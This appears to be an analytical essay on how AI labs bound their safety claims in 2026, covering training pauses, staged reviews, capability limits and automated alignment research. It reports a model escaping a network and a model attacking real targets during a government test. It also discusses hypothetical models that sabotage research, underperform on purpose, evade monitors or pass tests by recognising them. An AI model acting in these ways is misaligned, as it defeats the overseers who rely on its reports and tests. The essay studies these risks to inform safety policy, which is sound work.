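In 2026, OpenAI mostly bounded its alignment work with conditions. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", but it did not specify how much would be enough.

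After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, and OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers of the network. Engineers can check whether they have closed a known way out of a network, but they have no similar test for alignment, so a pause that depends on evidence of alignment could last much longer or end arbitrarily.

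On September 28 OpenAI also delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay is evidence that an internal review can stop a release, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

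In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a process with three stages and a safety review before each move to the next.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Company systems, including source code and the internet | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
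| Public release | Many kinds of users and tasks | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI does not think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It relies on alignment much more once staff start using a model, so the review before then matters a great deal. OpenAI's testers replay records of real coding work inside the company, which should resemble staff use more closely than invented scenarios do.

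OpenAI also decides the outcome of its own reviews. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group makes recommendations, company leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Reviewers inside the company know the systems well, but the people who make the final decision also stand to lose from a delay.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. The argument for such a change is that if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful rival may take the lead. This is plausible, but it applies in almost any race, so a company that accepts it would rarely pause first.

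Critics saw the decision as a broken promise. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited the decision. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

Anthropic maintains that its commitment to developing AI safely hasn't changed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company also argues that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That argument is harder to accept because Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a British government test that July. But the test ran on the government's systems, so it is weaker evidence about the safeguards on Anthropic's own.

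Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Since February, Anthropic's critics have had more reason to emphasise requirement over willingness.

Outside reviewers can check such decisions only if they can see the evidence and tell others about it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the argument themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans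 to give several outside organisations similar access, which would at least let reviewers check each other.

### A shared limit on capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that all AI developers agree not to exceed a set level of capability until people reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggests measuring capability partly by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

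With such a limit, developers would not need to forecast when the milestone will arrive, but they would still want to know how soon they will reach the limit. A recent change in the pretraining loss trend shows how quickly that forecast can go wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.05 takes more than two years at the old rate and about four months at the new one.

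Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He supports shared measurements but sees three problems with a limit on loss:

- It misses improvements from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.
- Developers could change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model.
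- The limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would make the limit harder to evade but harder to agree on, since developers would have to decide what to do when the measures conflict.

A commenter on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises the more basic problem that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming training is safe, even if it is. Reaching a clearly defined milestone might not make the next model safe. For example, a company that builds a better monitor still has to show that the monitor works on a model more capable than any it has tried.

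### Handing alignment research to AI

If people can't produce the evidence fast enough, AI systems might help, a possibility Carlsmith considers in an essay on automating alignment research. His intermediate target, like Leike's, is an AI system that can safely do alignment research, and his must do it at least as well as the best human experts. Building such a system is no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and people might manage it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence directly.

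Carlsmith distinguishes this target from a full handover, after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. A developer could reach the target while people still supervise the work, for example by reading the research as it appears and intervening only when they find a problem.

His account of how automation could fail implies several conditions for success. Some of them are much easier to test than others.

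| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The AI can match the best researchers | Give it problems that experts have solved but not published |
| The developer has the training data and has done the work to make it good at research | Compare its results before and after that effort |
| People can tell good research from bad | Hide known errors in papers and count how many reviewers find |
| The AI is not secretly working against them | No reliable test |
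| There is enough time and computing power to use it | Reserve the computing power and limit new capabilities |

A supervised AI researcher is a fairly well-bounded target because it could pass most of these tests before anyone had aligned a superintelligence. The main gap is the test for a hidden agenda, which might lead a system to sabotage its research or deliberately underperform.

Some alignment research is also harder to judge than the rest. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that experiments or formal proofs can check, such as testing whether a training method reduces deception. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did work of this kind. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it, because experts already disagree about which existing work is good. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to find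 better ways of judging the rest.

Companies face similar problems when they automate other kinds of research, so they have commercial reasons to solve them. But Carlsmith notes that a mistake in alignment research may do more damage than one in other fields, and that solutions from other sciences may arrive too late.

Passing these tests once would not be enough for a full handover, because people who no longer check the work may not notice when the system changes or when a test turns out to have been misleading. A developer could set a date for the handover, but that would not ensure that these conditions are met by then.

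### The first system that can defeat its overseers

Each bounded claim covers a particular system in a particular use. The main objection to relying on such claims is that the most dangerous system may be the first one they fail to cover. A developer could test twenty generations of models and find each one safe because none was capable enough to evade control. The twenty-first might be capable enough, and might pass the same tests by recognising them as tests. The earlier results would then be poor evidence that the twenty-first is safe.

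A strict rule against using any system without a valid safety case would help, because a gap in the evidence would then block the new system's use. But the rule protects people only if every developer follows it and someone notices when the old safety case no longer applies.

The best reply draws on Carlsmith's intermediate target, a trustworthy AI alignment researcher. He expects any AI capable of taking control from people to be capable of expert alignment research too, so developers would probably have useful AI researchers for some time before anyone lost control. The bounded claims would have to hold only until people had that trustworthy researcher to help them work out what to test next, so they would not have to cover superintelligence.

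This reply depends on how far apart the two abilities arrive. If models can do expert research a few years before they can defeat their overseers, people will have time to use them and check the results. If both abilities arrive in the same model, the safety case for the AI researcher has to cover the kind of system the objection describes. Carlsmith considers a lack of time an extremely serious way to fail, even with a good AI researcher, so he also wants developers to restrain the growth of AI capabilities.
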